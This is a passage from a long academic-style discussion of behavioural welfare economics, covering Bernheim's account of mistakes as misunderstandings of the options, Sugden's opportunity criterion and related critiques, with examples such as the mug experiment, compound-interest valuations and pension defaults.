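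Some obvious mistakes also involve no conflict among a person's attitudes. For example, a British electricity customer changed supplier to save money and ended up paying more. She wanted a lower bill, believed that the new supplier was cheaper, and intended to switch, and these attitudes fit together. The evidential account can disqualify her preference because it rests on a false belief, but that condition is separate from coherence. She was wrong about what the new contract would cost her, and she could not have discovered this by comparing her attitudes with one another.

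## The view that a mistake is a misunderstanding of the options

The customer who switched to a more expensive electricity supplier misunderstood what she was buying. The economist B. Douglas Bernheim thinks that economists have good grounds for overruling a choice only when the person misunderstood her options in some such way. Otherwise, economists should respect what she chose, even if it conflicts with her other choices. They don't need to know what she would prefer if she reasoned perfectly, but they have to accept that some questions about her welfare will have no definite answer.

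### A ranking with gaps

Bernheim developed the formal part of this view with Antonio Rangel. Their paper *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) describes a decision as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an ancillary condition, an influence on the choice that the analyst treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. Salant and Rubinstein call this a frame. The analyst can discard any choices he considers poor guides to the person's welfare, and the decisions he keeps form the welfare-relevant domain. Option x is unambiguously better than y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y in that domain when x is available.

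Suppose a single student values a mug at $7.12 when she owns it and at $3.12 when she doesn't, the median figures for sellers and choosers in the mug experiment. At any price below $3.12, she takes the mug whether or not she owns it, so the mug ranks above the money. At any price above $7.12, she takes the money either way, so the money ranks above the mug. Between those prices, she keeps the mug if she owns it and takes the money if she doesn't, so neither ranks above the other.

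The word "never" makes this standard demanding. If a customer takes fruit on 99 days and cake on the hundredth, the economist cannot rank the two without showing that she misunderstood something on the day she took the cake. Observing her choices under more conditions can only remove rankings, but discarding choices can add them. For example, if the student asked for $7.12 only because she thought she was supposed to haggle, the economist could discard that answer and value the mug at $3.12.

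The ranking can't be circular, even if the person's choices are. Thoma's flat-hunter chooses D over C, E over D, and C over E. Suppose she always takes E when all three are on offer. She then sometimes chooses E when C is available, so C is not unambiguously better than E, which breaks the circle. E ranks above D, and D above C, but E and C are unranked because she takes C when those are the only two. The ranking therefore isn't transitive, but no flat ranks above E. If she instead took each of the three on different days, depending on her commute or the pictures on the wall, no flat would rank above any other.

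In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim proves that P* is the only ranking that meets three requirements. It must contain no cycles, it must put x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and it must never imply that she could have done better than an option she chose within the welfare-relevant domain. The last requirement is why P* must leave some pairs of options unranked. An economist who ranked the mug above $5 would imply that the student was mistaken to take $5 when she didn't own the mug. He should already have discarded that choice if he has evidence of a mistake, and otherwise he has no basis for the ranking. The dispute about mistakes is therefore about which choices to discard.

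Bernheim and Rangel don't require choices to satisfy expected utility theory, so the usual Allais choices need no correction. Someone who always takes Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 has ranked both pairs unambiguously. A pair is left unranked only if she changes her mind about it, as Savage did when he gave up Gamble 4 for Gamble 3. He had known the odds both times, so neither choice would count as a mistake and the two gambles would be unranked for him, even though he felt he had corrected an error.

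### Getting the options wrong

Bernheim and Rangel left open which choices to discard. Bernheim supplies a rule in his 2016 article. He begins by denying that people carry a complete ranking in their heads. He may be worried about a family conflict, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite all at once, without any overall sensation of how well he is doing. He weighs these feelings against one another only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights may depend on the context. If they do, a conflict between two choices doesn't show that either departed from a true preference.

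People can still be wrong about what they are choosing. Bernheim imagines Norma, who must choose between two closed boxes. She has looked inside both, but has forgotten that the yellow one contains pears and thinks it contains bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she picks the yellow box over the red one, which contains apples. Bernheim calls her ranking of the fruits a direct judgement, because it concerns things she cares about for their own sake. He calls her ranking of the boxes an indirect judgement, because she cares about a box only for what it contains. He argues that behavioural economists have given reasons to doubt many indirect judgements but no direct ones.

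Bernheim defines a choice as a mistake if it meets two conditions. First, the person must have understood her options in a way that was inconsistent with the information available to her, which he calls characterization failure. Second, she must be disposed to choose another available option when she doesn't have this misunderstanding. Norma's choice meets both conditions. If she had preferred pears to apples, she would have picked the right box for the wrong reason, and her choice would not have been a mistake.

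Regret alone doesn't establish a mistake. If Norma opens the box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind, but if she says she thought there were bananas inside, she has identified a misunderstanding. Economists can also look for misunderstandings by asking people factual questions before they choose, or by studying how people pay attention, remember and learn.

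Economists don't always need to know exactly what went wrong. Köszegi and Rabin model the gambler's fallacy to remove its effect from a person's bets. Bernheim would instead rename the two sides of the coin after every toss, so that heads might become "dogs" and then "Wilma", without telling the gambler which name refers to which side. The gambler could no longer think that tails was due, and his bets would probably stop depending on earlier tosses. The economist could then use those bets instead of the original ones.

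The rule excludes some corrections that other economists accept. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found in 2009 that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till. In their welfare analysis, they treat the choices made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim points out that shoppers in their survey knew about the tax. The shoppers may have failed to think of it while shopping, which would be a misunderstanding. Or the new tags may have made them think harder about what else they could do with the money, and so weigh the same facts differently. Bernheim would treat the purchases made without the new tags as mistakes only with evidence that shoppers had overlooked the tax.

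### Teaching people about compound interest

To apply the rule, economists need to compare people's choices when the options are obscure with their choices when the options are plain. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, did this for investments that earn compound interest. They asked participants the most they would pay for each of two equivalent investments, one described by its interest rate and the other by its final payment. They didn't tell participants that the two were equivalent.

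Bernheim gives an example of two assets that are worth the same. One is $10 invested for 15 days at 6% a day, compounded daily, which grows to about $24. The other is a promise of $24 in 15 days. Someone who forgets that interest earns interest will expect only $19 from the investment. Suppose that she would pay $18 for the promise but only $15 for the investment, and that she fails a test on compound interest. The economist discards the $15 and takes $18 as what either asset is worth to her. He doesn't ask whether she is too impatient in valuing $24 in 15 days at $18 now.

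The expected loss from her misunderstanding also depends on the gap between the two figures. She makes a bad decision only if the price falls between $15 and $18, when she refuses an asset she would have wanted. If every price from $0 to $24 is equally likely, this happens one time in eight and costs her $1.50 on average, so her expected loss is about 19 cents. If the gap doubles, both the chance of a bad decision and its average cost double, so the expected loss quadruples.

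Ambuehl and colleagues used this measure to compare two lessons based on a popular book about investing. The lessons differed only in that one included practice questions with individual feedback. Both improved participants' scores on a test of financial knowledge and substantially raised the amounts they would pay for assets with compound interest. Because people tend to underestimate compounding, both lessons were about equally effective by the usual standards. But only the lesson with practice and feedback reduced the average gap between the two valuations. Without practice, participants generally raised their valuations, including those who already overestimated compounding.

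In two further treatments, the researchers tested the lesson's content separately from its rhetoric, which included a saying attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe. The rhetoric alone produced most of the change in valuations but almost none of the gain in knowledge, while the content alone produced roughly the full gain in knowledge but little change in valuations. Without practice, participants learned how compound interest works but changed their valuations mainly in response to the rhetoric.

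This is good evidence that economists can detect and measure some mistakes without a theory of what people should want. The decisions were small and artificial, and people might take more care over their pensions. But Ambuehl and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of non-faculty staff at the University of Southern California had spent less than an hour deciding how much to save for retirement and where to invest it.

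### Choosing a pension default

When many choices conflict and nobody can show that any of them rests on a misunderstanding, the ranking might have too many gaps to be useful. Bernheim's main evidence that this need not happen is a 2015 study of American pension plans, which he wrote with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov. Employees who stay with the default contribution rate behave as if changing it were a large burden. If the explanation is procrastination or inattention, they would behave as if the burden were very small in other conditions, such as when they could commit a day in advance.

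Bernheim reports that economists who disagree about the size of this cost still reach surprisingly similar estimates of welfare and recommend similar defaults, whichever choices they treat as welfare-relevant. This is because only employees who opt out bear the cost, and most of them behave as if it were low.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 employees opt out and behave as if doing so cost them $50 each, while the other 80 behave as if it would cost them $2,000 each. An economist who treats these costs as real subtracts $1,000 from the group's welfare, and one who thinks they are illusory subtracts nothing. Neither subtracts anything for the 80 who stayed. The two economists' estimates differ by only $10 per employee, even though they disagree about whether most of the workforce faces a real cost of $2,000.

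The ranges are narrow here because the economists disagree only about a cost that few people incur. If employees also take the default as a hint about how much to save, the value they place on the contributions themselves will vary with the default, and the ranges could be much wider.

### Deciding what is irrelevant

Two choices conflict only if the options were the same, so the analyst must first decide which features of a situation belong to the options. If he included them all, Bernheim and Rangel note, each option would be available in only one decision, and the person's choices would offer little guidance about any other. They suggest asking what would change if a planner chose for her. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option. The moment at which she makes up her mind would no longer apply, because it is a fact about her act of choosing, so it is an ancillary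 condition. By this test, people's hunger when they eat the snack in the Amsterdam experiment is part of the outcome, and the time at which they order it is an ancillary condition.

The test works only if people don't care about the act of choosing itself. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes someone who always splits a prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty otherwise. He might be happier if somebody else gave him the whole prize, but a planner who copied his choices would split it. His choices could never show that he would be happier, because even if he could choose to have the whole prize forced on him, he would still be responsible for the result and might refuse out of guilt.

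The mug is a hard case for the test because a planner who sells a student's mug for $5 is still taking away something she had. If she minds losing it, her ownership is part of the outcome, and her two valuations don't conflict, because the mug is worth $7.12 to her when she has it and $3.12 when she doesn't. Bernheim suggests that economists treat anything that demonstrably confuses people as an ancillary condition, and otherwise ask people what they care about. He and Rangel accept that analysts will sometimes disagree about what counts as an ancillary condition.

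Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, who stated part of the critique of purification as four axioms, distinguish the features that influence a person's choice from those she knows about and those relevant to her welfare (*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, 2026). They stress that the theorist decides which features are relevant, and they think economists should be more open about these decisions. For instance, a theorist may assume that voters should care whether a candidate has artificially boosted his visibility on social media, while a particular voter regards this as an acceptable campaign tactic.

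Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also think that Bernheim and Rangel lack a clear theory of error, and they propose a principle they call consumer autonomy. On this principle, we can treat a person's choice as showing what is better for her only if she knows about every irrelevant feature that influenced it. Bernheim's rule concerns only her knowledge of the options. A canteen customer may know exactly what the cake and the fruit will do for her but not realise that the display makes her more likely to choose the cake. Bernheim would still count her choice, while Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would want her to learn about the display first. Even then they wouldn't always defer to her, since people can know that a craving is driving them and wish it weren't.

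The principle of consumer autonomy would cover manipulation that Bernheim's rule misses, such as a scent that a supermarket uses to put customers in the mood to buy. But hardly anyone knows everything that influences her choices, so very few choices would count under a strict reading. The principle is more useful as a reason to tell people what is influencing them than as a test of which past choices to count.

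### How much understanding is enough

Bernheim needs a standard of correct reasoning because he counts both the gambler's fallacy and ignorance of compound interest as failures of understanding. This standard covers reasoning about facts, such as what an investment will pay, and it comes from arithmetic and probability theory. Neither requires anyone to weigh health against pleasure in a particular way, so SuperReasoner, who knew everything and still could not rank the cake and the fruit, does not undermine Bernheim's definition.

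The standard is less clear if understanding has to be vivid as well as accurate. Sugden's drinker, who cut down only while another man's death was fresh in his mind, could probably have answered a questionnaire about alcohol equally well before and after the memory faded. If understanding requires only accurate knowledge, neither level of drinking is a mistake. If the drinker must also appreciate the risk vividly enough, the economist has to say how vividly, and again faces the critics' complaint that nobody has described ideal reasoning.

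Bernheim and Rangel argued in 2004 that addictive drugs disrupt the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, causing it to exaggerate the connection. Bernheim counts the resulting choices as characterization failures. But a long-term user may be able to state the drug's effects accurately, so the failure must lie in an automatic forecast rather than in his stated beliefs. Bernheim insists that this argument depends on specific evidence about the brain and does not extend to every case in which people give in to a temptation they had planned to resist.

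The same difficulty affects Bernheim's account of nudges. He imagines Norman, who knows little about finance. Norman would save nothing for retirement if left alone, but would save 10% of his income after seeing government advertisements with happy pensioners on cruise ships. He does not understand the consequences in either case, so Bernheim discards both choices. He considers instead what Norman would choose after an expert had explained the consequences without recommending anything and Norman had shown that he understood. Suppose Norman would then save 8%, but would choose saving 10% over saving nothing. Bernheim can conclude that the advertisements make Norman better off without assuming that people ought to save more.

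The expert seems to bring back Harsanyi's condition that a person know all the relevant facts. But Norman has to understand only this one decision, and the economist can observe what he does. A more serious problem is that an explanation can sway Norman as well as inform him. One expert might dwell on poverty in old age, and another on what a young family could do with the money now. If Norman saved 8% after the first conversation and 4% after the second, and passed the same test after both, Bernheim would have to keep both choices. Better information would have ruled out saving nothing, but it would not have identified a single correct rate.

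### Conflicts that survive understanding

Many people think that their worst mistakes are failures of self-control, and these often involve no misunderstanding. Bernheim describes Norma choosing wine at a party while wishing that she could stop drinking so much. If she means it, she would have committed herself to soda beforehand. She knows what both drinks will do to her, so on this view neither ranks above the other. In *Nudge*, her lack of complete self-control would be enough to make the wine a bad decision. Bernheim (2021) replies in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* that someone with a weak will is still exercising it, and that critics of such choices usually object to her aims. He also suspects that economists who always side with the earlier, more patient choice are workaholics who think everyone should be like them. His reply seems too quick when Norma herself objects,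 but her complaint at the party doesn't prove that her earlier view is better.

Sugden criticises Bernheim and Rangel's framework in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He observes that they don't assume everyone has context-independent preferences, but that they rank two options only if a person's choices between them don't vary with context once the analyst has discarded her mistakes. He asks why her welfare shouldn't depend on context if her choices do. He has also called their advice to live with the remaining ambiguity "rather unhelpful".

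Bernheim answers the charge of unhelpfulness by saying that a range can be enough to guide policy, as in the pension study. He adds that Sugden has since said he regrets the remark, partly because Sugden's own book accepts imprecise measures of costs and benefits. Both have a point, because how useful a range is depends on the decision. If customers take whichever of cake and fruit is in front, the cafeteria director can't rank the two from their choices. But if they never take liquorice when another snack is available, she can safely replace it.

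Thoma (2021) answers the deeper objection in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. She agrees with Sugden that purification fails if it treats preferences as the attitudes that make up a person's interests. People who choose inconsistently seldom have consistent preferences already, and the preferences they would have in ideal conditions may be irrelevant to them as they are. For example, if Thoma knew everything ever published, she might lose all desire to read, but that wouldn't show that reading is of no interest to her now.

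Thoma's solution is to locate a person's interests in her desires for features of the options, such as taste, health and low cost. A preference for one snack over another is then a judgement about which serves those desires better overall, and it can be wrong. Suppose a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pies because she doesn't know they are sweet and contain no meat. She makes a mistake by the standard of her own desires when she takes a snack she would like less. Bernheim's rule lets economists discard that choice.

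This also explains why only choices that stay the same across contexts produce a ranking. If a customer takes one snack over another in every context, her desires probably clearly favour it. If her choice changes with the display, and she has misunderstood nothing, her desires may be too imprecise to favour either snack, in which case each choice is a permissible way of weighing them. The economist might also lack evidence of a mistake, and Thoma thinks anyone who wants to avoid paternalism should then leave open whether the customer made one. This explanation does not require an inner rational agent who would always choose the same snack.

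Thoma's defence is persuasive for customers whose desires are stable but who weigh them differently in different contexts. It is weaker if the desires change with the context, as when the sight of a cake makes someone hungry for it. Bernheim allows that even direct judgements may vary in this way. A choice that never varies is also weaker evidence of what customers want if the economist has observed it in only a narrow range of contexts. If every shop in town puts sweets beside the till, customers may buy them everywhere mainly because of where they are placed, rather than how much they want them.

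Thoma ends with a doubt about her own solution, which permits economists to overrule people who have chosen the wrong means to their ends. That is still a form of paternalism. Economists who think that a person's aims determine what is good for her have a reason to correct a vegetarian who is wrong about mince pies. But economists who defer to people's aims out of respect for autonomy do so even when those aims are bad for them, and Thoma asks why they should not also defer to people who are wrong about the means.

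## The view that welfare can be judged without true preferences or a theory of error

Thoma asked why economists who respect people's aims should not also respect the means they choose. Robert Sugden goes further and would have economists stop judging choices as right or wrong. He doubts that people have purified preferences for economists to recover, and he proposes evaluating markets and policies by what people are free to choose, regardless of what they do choose.

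### More to choose from

Sugden first set out this standard in *The opportunity criterion* (2004) and developed it in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018). For a single person, the standard is that more opportunity is better for her than less, whether or not her choices are consistent. Suppose Joe has $10 and two cafeterias sell the same food at different prices. The table shows what he could leave with.

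| | First cafeteria ($2 a dish) | Second cafeteria ($3 a dish) |
|---|---|---|
| If he takes fruit | Fruit and $8 | Fruit and $7 |
| If he takes cake | Cake and $8 | Cake and $7 |
| If he takes nothing | $10 | $10 |

Joe takes whichever dish is in front, so an economist can't tell which he prefers. But whatever Joe could have at the second cafeteria, he could also have at the first, with at least as much money left over. The first therefore gives him more opportunity, and the economist has assumed only that Joe values money. This standard does not rank a cafeteria that sells fruit and cake against one that sells fruit and crisps at the same price, since each offers something the other lacks. It also does not rank two displays of the same food, so it doesn't help a director decide where to put the cake.

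In a whole economy, one person's opportunities depend on what others will trade, so *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) states the criterion for everyone together. It requires that people's choices add up to the goods that exist, and that any physically possible exchange the rules don't allow would leave at least one person with the same goods and less money than she could have had without it.

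In a simplified example, Ann has a mug, Ben has cash, and both may trade mugs at $5. They can't trade at $4 or $6, but Ann would have no reason to accept $4, and Ben would have no reason to pay $6, when $5 is available. This market meets the criterion. A ban on selling mugs does not, because it blocks a sale at $5 that both of them might conceivably want. The ban fails the criterion even if Ann has become too attached to her mug to sell it and Ben wouldn't pay more than $3.

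Sugden proves that every competitive equilibrium meets the criterion, even if people's choices depend on the context, as long as those choices are predictable enough for prices to balance supply and demand. The result resembles the classic theorem that a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off, but it does not rely on that theorem's assumption that preferences are consistent. Neither result shows whether the distribution is fair.

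Bernheim objects that an economy either meets the criterion or fails it, so economists cannot use it to rank economies that fail. Sugden concedes this and sketches an extension that compares the exchanges open to each group of people. If two competitive economies remove a barrier between them, groups with members on both sides can make more exchanges, so opportunity in this sense increases. However, prices may move against some individuals, who can then afford less than before.

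Bernheim also suspects that the criterion will often fail to rank alternatives, as his own ranking does when choices conflict. Sugden answers that his model makes almost no use of what people actually choose, so conflicts between their choices can't weaken it. This is correct, but it also means an economist who uses the criterion learns nothing about how people's lives turn out. Sunstein makes this objection, insisting that the kinds of lives people are able to have matter most.

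### Advice to citizens

Sugden replies that he is writing for citizens who are looking for arrangements that each of them has reason to accept, not for anyone whose job is to judge other people's lives. He calls this approach contractarian. His 2013 article *The behavioural economist and the social planner* contrasts it with the usual approach in welfare economics, which addresses a social planner, an imaginary benevolent despot who wants to maximise everyone's wellbeing.

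In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares such a citizen to a 30-year-old choosing a pension. She has good reason to want a larger pension, though she can't know whether at 75 she will spend it on a cruise, on social care or on rehoming stray dogs. A financial adviser can recommend the larger pension without having an opinion on any of these uses.

People often ask Sugden what he would do about the morbidly obese. *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* (Collins, 2018) quotes his answer from the book, which is that if he saw an obese stranger ordering a huge breakfast in the middle of the afternoon, he would mind his own business. He suspects the questioner wants to know what he would do if he had the power to change everyone's diet, and replies that he is "not a benevolent autocrat, nor the adviser to one". He also points to a sentence in *Nudge*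 saying that *we* should try harder to help *them* save for retirement. Since most readers of *Nudge* are savers and very few design pension schemes, he thinks readers would more naturally say that *they* should try harder to help *us*.

Sugden allows policies that correct mistakes, provided the people who make the mistakes recognise them as such. Most consumers would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses prominent. Sunstein defends fuel economy rules for carmakers, arguing that buyers neglect running costs even when a label displays them. Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves think they make this mistake. If they don't, he sees no contractarian argument for the rules.

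This condition still allows remedies for errors that people are unaware of, because Sugden lets an economist point out an error before asking people to accept the remedy. The electricity customer who switched to a more expensive supplier doesn't know that she is overpaying, but she would hardly deny it once she saw the two bills side by side.

Sugden also accepts that Bernheim's Norma makes a mistake when she picks a box because she has forgotten what is in it. He is less willing to count ignorance of compound interest as a mistake. He compares the two descriptions in Ambuehl and colleagues' experiment, by interest rate and by final payment, to two languages, neither more correct than the other. He argues that ordinary buyers don't work out the payment and then discount it, so there may be no factual belief to correct. This argument is persuasive for someone who forms no expectation, but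 someone who expects $19 from an investment that will pay $24 has a false belief about the payment, whichever description she was given.

### Future preferences as one's own

Someone who knows that her choices are inconsistent might wonder why she should welcome options that she may use badly. Sugden answers with an ideal he calls the responsible agent, who regards whatever she will want in the future as her own preference, even if she can't predict it or would now like it to be different. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he describes this attitude as delegating later decisions to herself. She may act on a whim, think hard about her reasons, or follow a taste she has deliberately cultivated, and the decision is hers in every case. Sugden rejects the suggestion that she isn't autonomous if ordinary psychological mechanisms govern her choices, asking what else could govern them.

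In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein treat New Year's resolutions as a clue to what people really want, since hardly anyone resolves to drink more. Sugden imagines Jane, who resolves at New Year to drink less and later orders an extra glass of wine in a restaurant. New Year traditions prompted her resolution, just as the restaurant prompts her order. If she thinks at the table that life should have room for spontaneity, she has changed her mind. Sugden would see a failure of self-control only if, while ordering, she acknowledged that her true preference was to keep the resolution. He therefore keeps the ordinary idea of failing to carry out an intention, but applies it only when the person still holds the intention as she fails.

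Some addicts meet this condition and want fewer options. A competitive market serves them badly because a person can buy a way to bind herself and then buy a way to escape, so some restraints work only if the law forbids certain sales. In Sugden's formal work, an opportunity to restrict one's own future opportunities has no value. But he accepts that some people would choose to have others enforce limits on harmful and addictive products, that a contractarian has to take their wishes into account, and that his criterion may need amending for them. He maintains that such cases are exceptional, though he later conceded that his book showed "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are.

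Long menus may cause trouble even for people who don't want to restrict themselves. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, shoppers who could taste 24 jams bought less often than shoppers who could taste six. Sugden points out that later research did not replicate this result, and that Walmart and Amazon have thrived by offering enormous ranges. According to Collins, however, Sugden agrees that people choose worse from long lists of pension and insurance plans, where they have no settled preferences and little to guide them. To call those choices worse, Sugden needs a standard for judging the choices themselves, which the opportunity criterion doesn't supply.

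### Rules that suit their environment

Some of Sugden's allies defend the way people choose as well as their freedom to choose. In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman propose a standard of "inclusive rationality", by which a person is rational if she acts purposefully on her own preferences and beliefs, within the limits of her situation and her mind. Her preferences may be incomplete or inconsistent, perhaps because she is still finding out what she likes or because a conflict isn't worth resolving. Rizzo and Whitman accept that people make mistakes by their own standards and often try to correct them, but they deny that breaking an axiom of choice theory is enough to show a mistake.

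This standard is mainly useful for deciding who has to prove what. An economist who wants to correct someone must show that the person is falling short of one of their own aims, and that takes more knowledge of the person's life than a pair of inconsistent choices provides. The standard can serve this purpose even if, as one might object, hardly any behaviour fails it and calling someone rational is therefore no longer much of a compliment.

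The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases are good rules for situations in which nobody knows the probabilities. He calls a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. One of his favourite examples is splitting money equally among the investments on offer, which some behavioural economists regard as naive. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the equal split with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of data, and none of the 14 was consistently better. The sophisticated methods rely on estimates of future returns based on past ones, and errors in these estimates can outweigh the methods' gains. People who split equally will hold more shares if their employer adds another share fund to the list. Their choices therefore depend on context, but the rule may be as good as any they could use.

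The charge that belief in a basketball "hot hand" is a bias has weakened. Most fans think that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found no sign of this in players' records and concluded that the fans were seeing patterns in chance. In 2018, Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a flaw in the statistics that appears even in three tosses of a fair coin. The table leaves out the two sequences in which no toss follows a head.

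| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Heads among those tosses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the shares is 5/12, not 1/2, because each sequence counts equally however many tosses it contributes. A researcher who averages players' records this way will underestimate how often success follows success. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this in the original shooting data, they found evidence of a hot hand, so fans had some basis for believing in it, though they may still exaggerate it.

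The same table confirms that the gambler's fallacy is an error. Eight tosses in it follow a head, and four of them are heads, so someone who bets on tails after every head wins exactly half the time. Köszegi and Rabin's gambler gave up $5 to bet on the side she thought was due, but this did not improve her chance of winning.

Gigerenzer also thinks that people misjudge risks and that teaching can help. In one of his studies, only 21% of 160 gynaecologists knew that about one in ten women with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. After he taught them to think in numbers of women instead of percentages, 87% knew. He therefore still counts false belief as a kind of error, but prefers to correct it by changing how people receive information. Collins finds his defence of supposed biases strong but thinks he often takes it too far.

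### Sellers who arrange the choice

A rule that works well in one environment can fail in another, and sellers can design the environment. If people tend to take what is in front of them, a shop can put its most profitable goods there. Sugden would have regulators enforce two rules of fair dealing. Firms must not deceive customers about what they offer or hinder those who want to look elsewhere.

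Regulators can use these rules against many sharp practices without making any claim about what customers truly want. They can require a printer company to publish the combined price of the printer and its cartridges, and they can give customers time to cancel a purchase made under a deadline. They can require calorie counts on menus, and the policy has not failed if people keep ordering the same meals. Sugden treats the expensive insurance sold in car showrooms as a failure of competition, because the dealer has a temporary monopoly. Regulators don't have to decide whether buying it is irrational.

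But a restaurant owner who moves the cake to the front of the buffet doesn't deceive customers or block their way to the fruit, so under Sugden's rules they have no grounds for complaint.

### Seeing the choice from several places

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, think that such a customer has a complaint if he doesn't know that the position of the cake affects him. They imagine a man who regularly has lunch with colleagues at a restaurant with delicious desserts. A dessert would give him pleasure now but make him sleepy in the afternoon, and whether he orders one depends on his mood, his colleagues and the display. An economist who purifies his preferences judges his choice from outside every context, which they call the view from nowhere. Sugden leaves the judgement to the man as he is at the table, which they call the view from somewhere. They propose the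 view from manywhere, in which he should be able to imagine how the choice looks from the table and from his desk, and then decide for himself.

They turn this into a criterion. Let M be the set of features that influence a person's choice and K the set of features he knows about, so that M \ K is the set of influences he is unaware of. One situation is better than another if its M \ K is strictly contained in the other's. Suppose that a cake's size and position both influence the customer, but he has noticed only its size, so M \ K contains its position. If someone explains that customers tend to take whatever is in front, M \ K becomes empty and his situation improves. He may still take the cake, and may even decide to let the display settle the matter, but the economist doesn't have to say whether position is a good reason for choosing it.

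Lecouteux and Mitrouchev thus hold that neither cake nor fruit is the correct choice. They want to protect people from influences that they don't know about and might reject if they saw the choice from another perspective. They think behavioural economists should report their findings to the people who make the choices, not to officials who could use them to steer those choices.

One difficulty is that a person has to compare the two views in some particular context, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev admit that the outcome will very likely depend on that context. They can reply that they want him to take responsibility for his choice, not to discover a stable ranking. If he considered how he would feel in the afternoon and ordered the dessert anyway, he can't fairly blame his lunchtime self when he gets sleepy later.

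Awareness is less helpful to an addict, who may know exactly which street corner sets off his craving and still be unable to walk past it. Yet by the criterion, there is nothing left to improve in his situation.

### How preferences are formed

Dold and Schubert (2018), in *Toward A Behavioral Foundation of Normative Economics*, believe that Sugden has merely replaced the reflective planner, the self that purifiers favour, with whichever self is choosing at the time. In their view, most people do not embrace every preference they have, and sometimes resist one by using willpower or locking away the drink. Sugden answers that acting on one's later preferences may include reflecting on them, but Dold and Schubert want economists to examine how people acquire those preferences.

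Dold and Schubert describe people as "loci of learning", who build a character over a lifetime by trying out preferences and keeping only some of them. In their view, a policy or a market harms someone if it shapes her preferences by a process she cannot accept as her own. By this standard, a pension default that raises saving might still do harm by relieving people of the need to think about retirement. They worry that people who never exercise self-control gradually lose it. The evidence for this is uncertain, since a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found little sign of a related effect, in which using willpower temporarily depletes it. Dold and Schubert also note that people can resent being steered. When the Dutch government passed a law that presumed consent to organ donation, registrations of refusal temporarily rose to about 40 times their earlier level.

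Dold and Schubert want policymakers to worry less about correcting mistakes, but they don't abandon the idea of a mistake. They think someone who lacks the time, information or imagination to foresee where her options will lead is likely to make decisions that leave her worse off. This is close to Bernheim's notion of a misunderstanding, though their remedy is education and practice in choosing.

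Sugden had already replied to an earlier version of the proposal by Schubert. He asks his reader to imagine choosing between a well-stocked supermarket and a niche shop that sells only things she has never tried for her weekly shopping. He thinks most people care more about getting what they want than about learning to want something new. He also suggests that Schubert is promoting an ideal of self-development that many citizens don't share.

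Dold and Schubert can answer that each person judges for herself whether the process is acceptable. This avoids imposing an ideal on her, but it may also mean that the worst processes count as acceptable. Someone raised to expect very little may accept both her upbringing and the modest preferences it gave her.

*Taking psychology seriously*, by Dold and Rizzo, adds that people value a sense of being competent and in control, and that Sugden's criterion leaves this out. They discuss a small German town where a hypermarket opens. Each resident may shop there because it is cheap, while the town loses something that most of them care about. Sugden replies that people can take their sense of control into account when they choose where to shop or work. But he concedes that his book did not consider how one person having more options might change other people's preferences. He also finds it credible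 that the same residents would vote to keep the town's traditional shops and then drive to the hypermarket. He addresses his criterion to them as shoppers, but does not claim that their preferences as shoppers have more authority than those they have as voters.

### Choosing for someone who cannot choose

All these proposals require a person who can choose, reflect or learn, and Bleichrodt and colleagues' unconscious patient can do none of these. Adding a third treatment to the list gives her no opportunity she can use, and her doctor can't ask her to look at the decision from another point of view.

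One reply is that she could have made the important choice earlier. Sugden thinks citizens can authorise officials to act as their agents, and a healthy person can similarly leave instructions or name a relative to decide for her. But if her instructions don't mention an operation with a 45% chance of success, the relative still has to judge whether it would be better for her than 14 certain years on medication.

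The doctor could also use regularisation, which makes no claim about what the patient truly wanted. But adjusting the patient's old survey answers changes which treatment they favour, so whoever chooses the adjustment also decides how much risk she should bear. Sugden designed his criterion for economic policy, where people can usually choose for themselves, and it can be useful there even if it doesn't help in this hospital. The doctor still needs some view of what is good for her patient, even if she leaves the two treatments unranked.

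## Whether people recognise their own choices as mistakes

A doctor whose patient is awake has an easier task, because she can point out that two of his survey answers conflict and ask whether he would like to change one. If he says one was a slip, she can call it a mistake without a theory of ideal reasoning. Savage applied this test to himself when he gave up Gamble 4, and even Sugden, who rejects purification, would let regulators correct errors that people acknowledge as their own. But people's second thoughts may depend on how they are asked, just as their first choices do.

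### Arguments for and against Savage's principle

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to choose between imaginary gambles like Allais's. People who violated the sure-thing principle then read a defence of it, while those who followed it read a defence of the Allais pattern. When they all chose again, violations were still the most common response.

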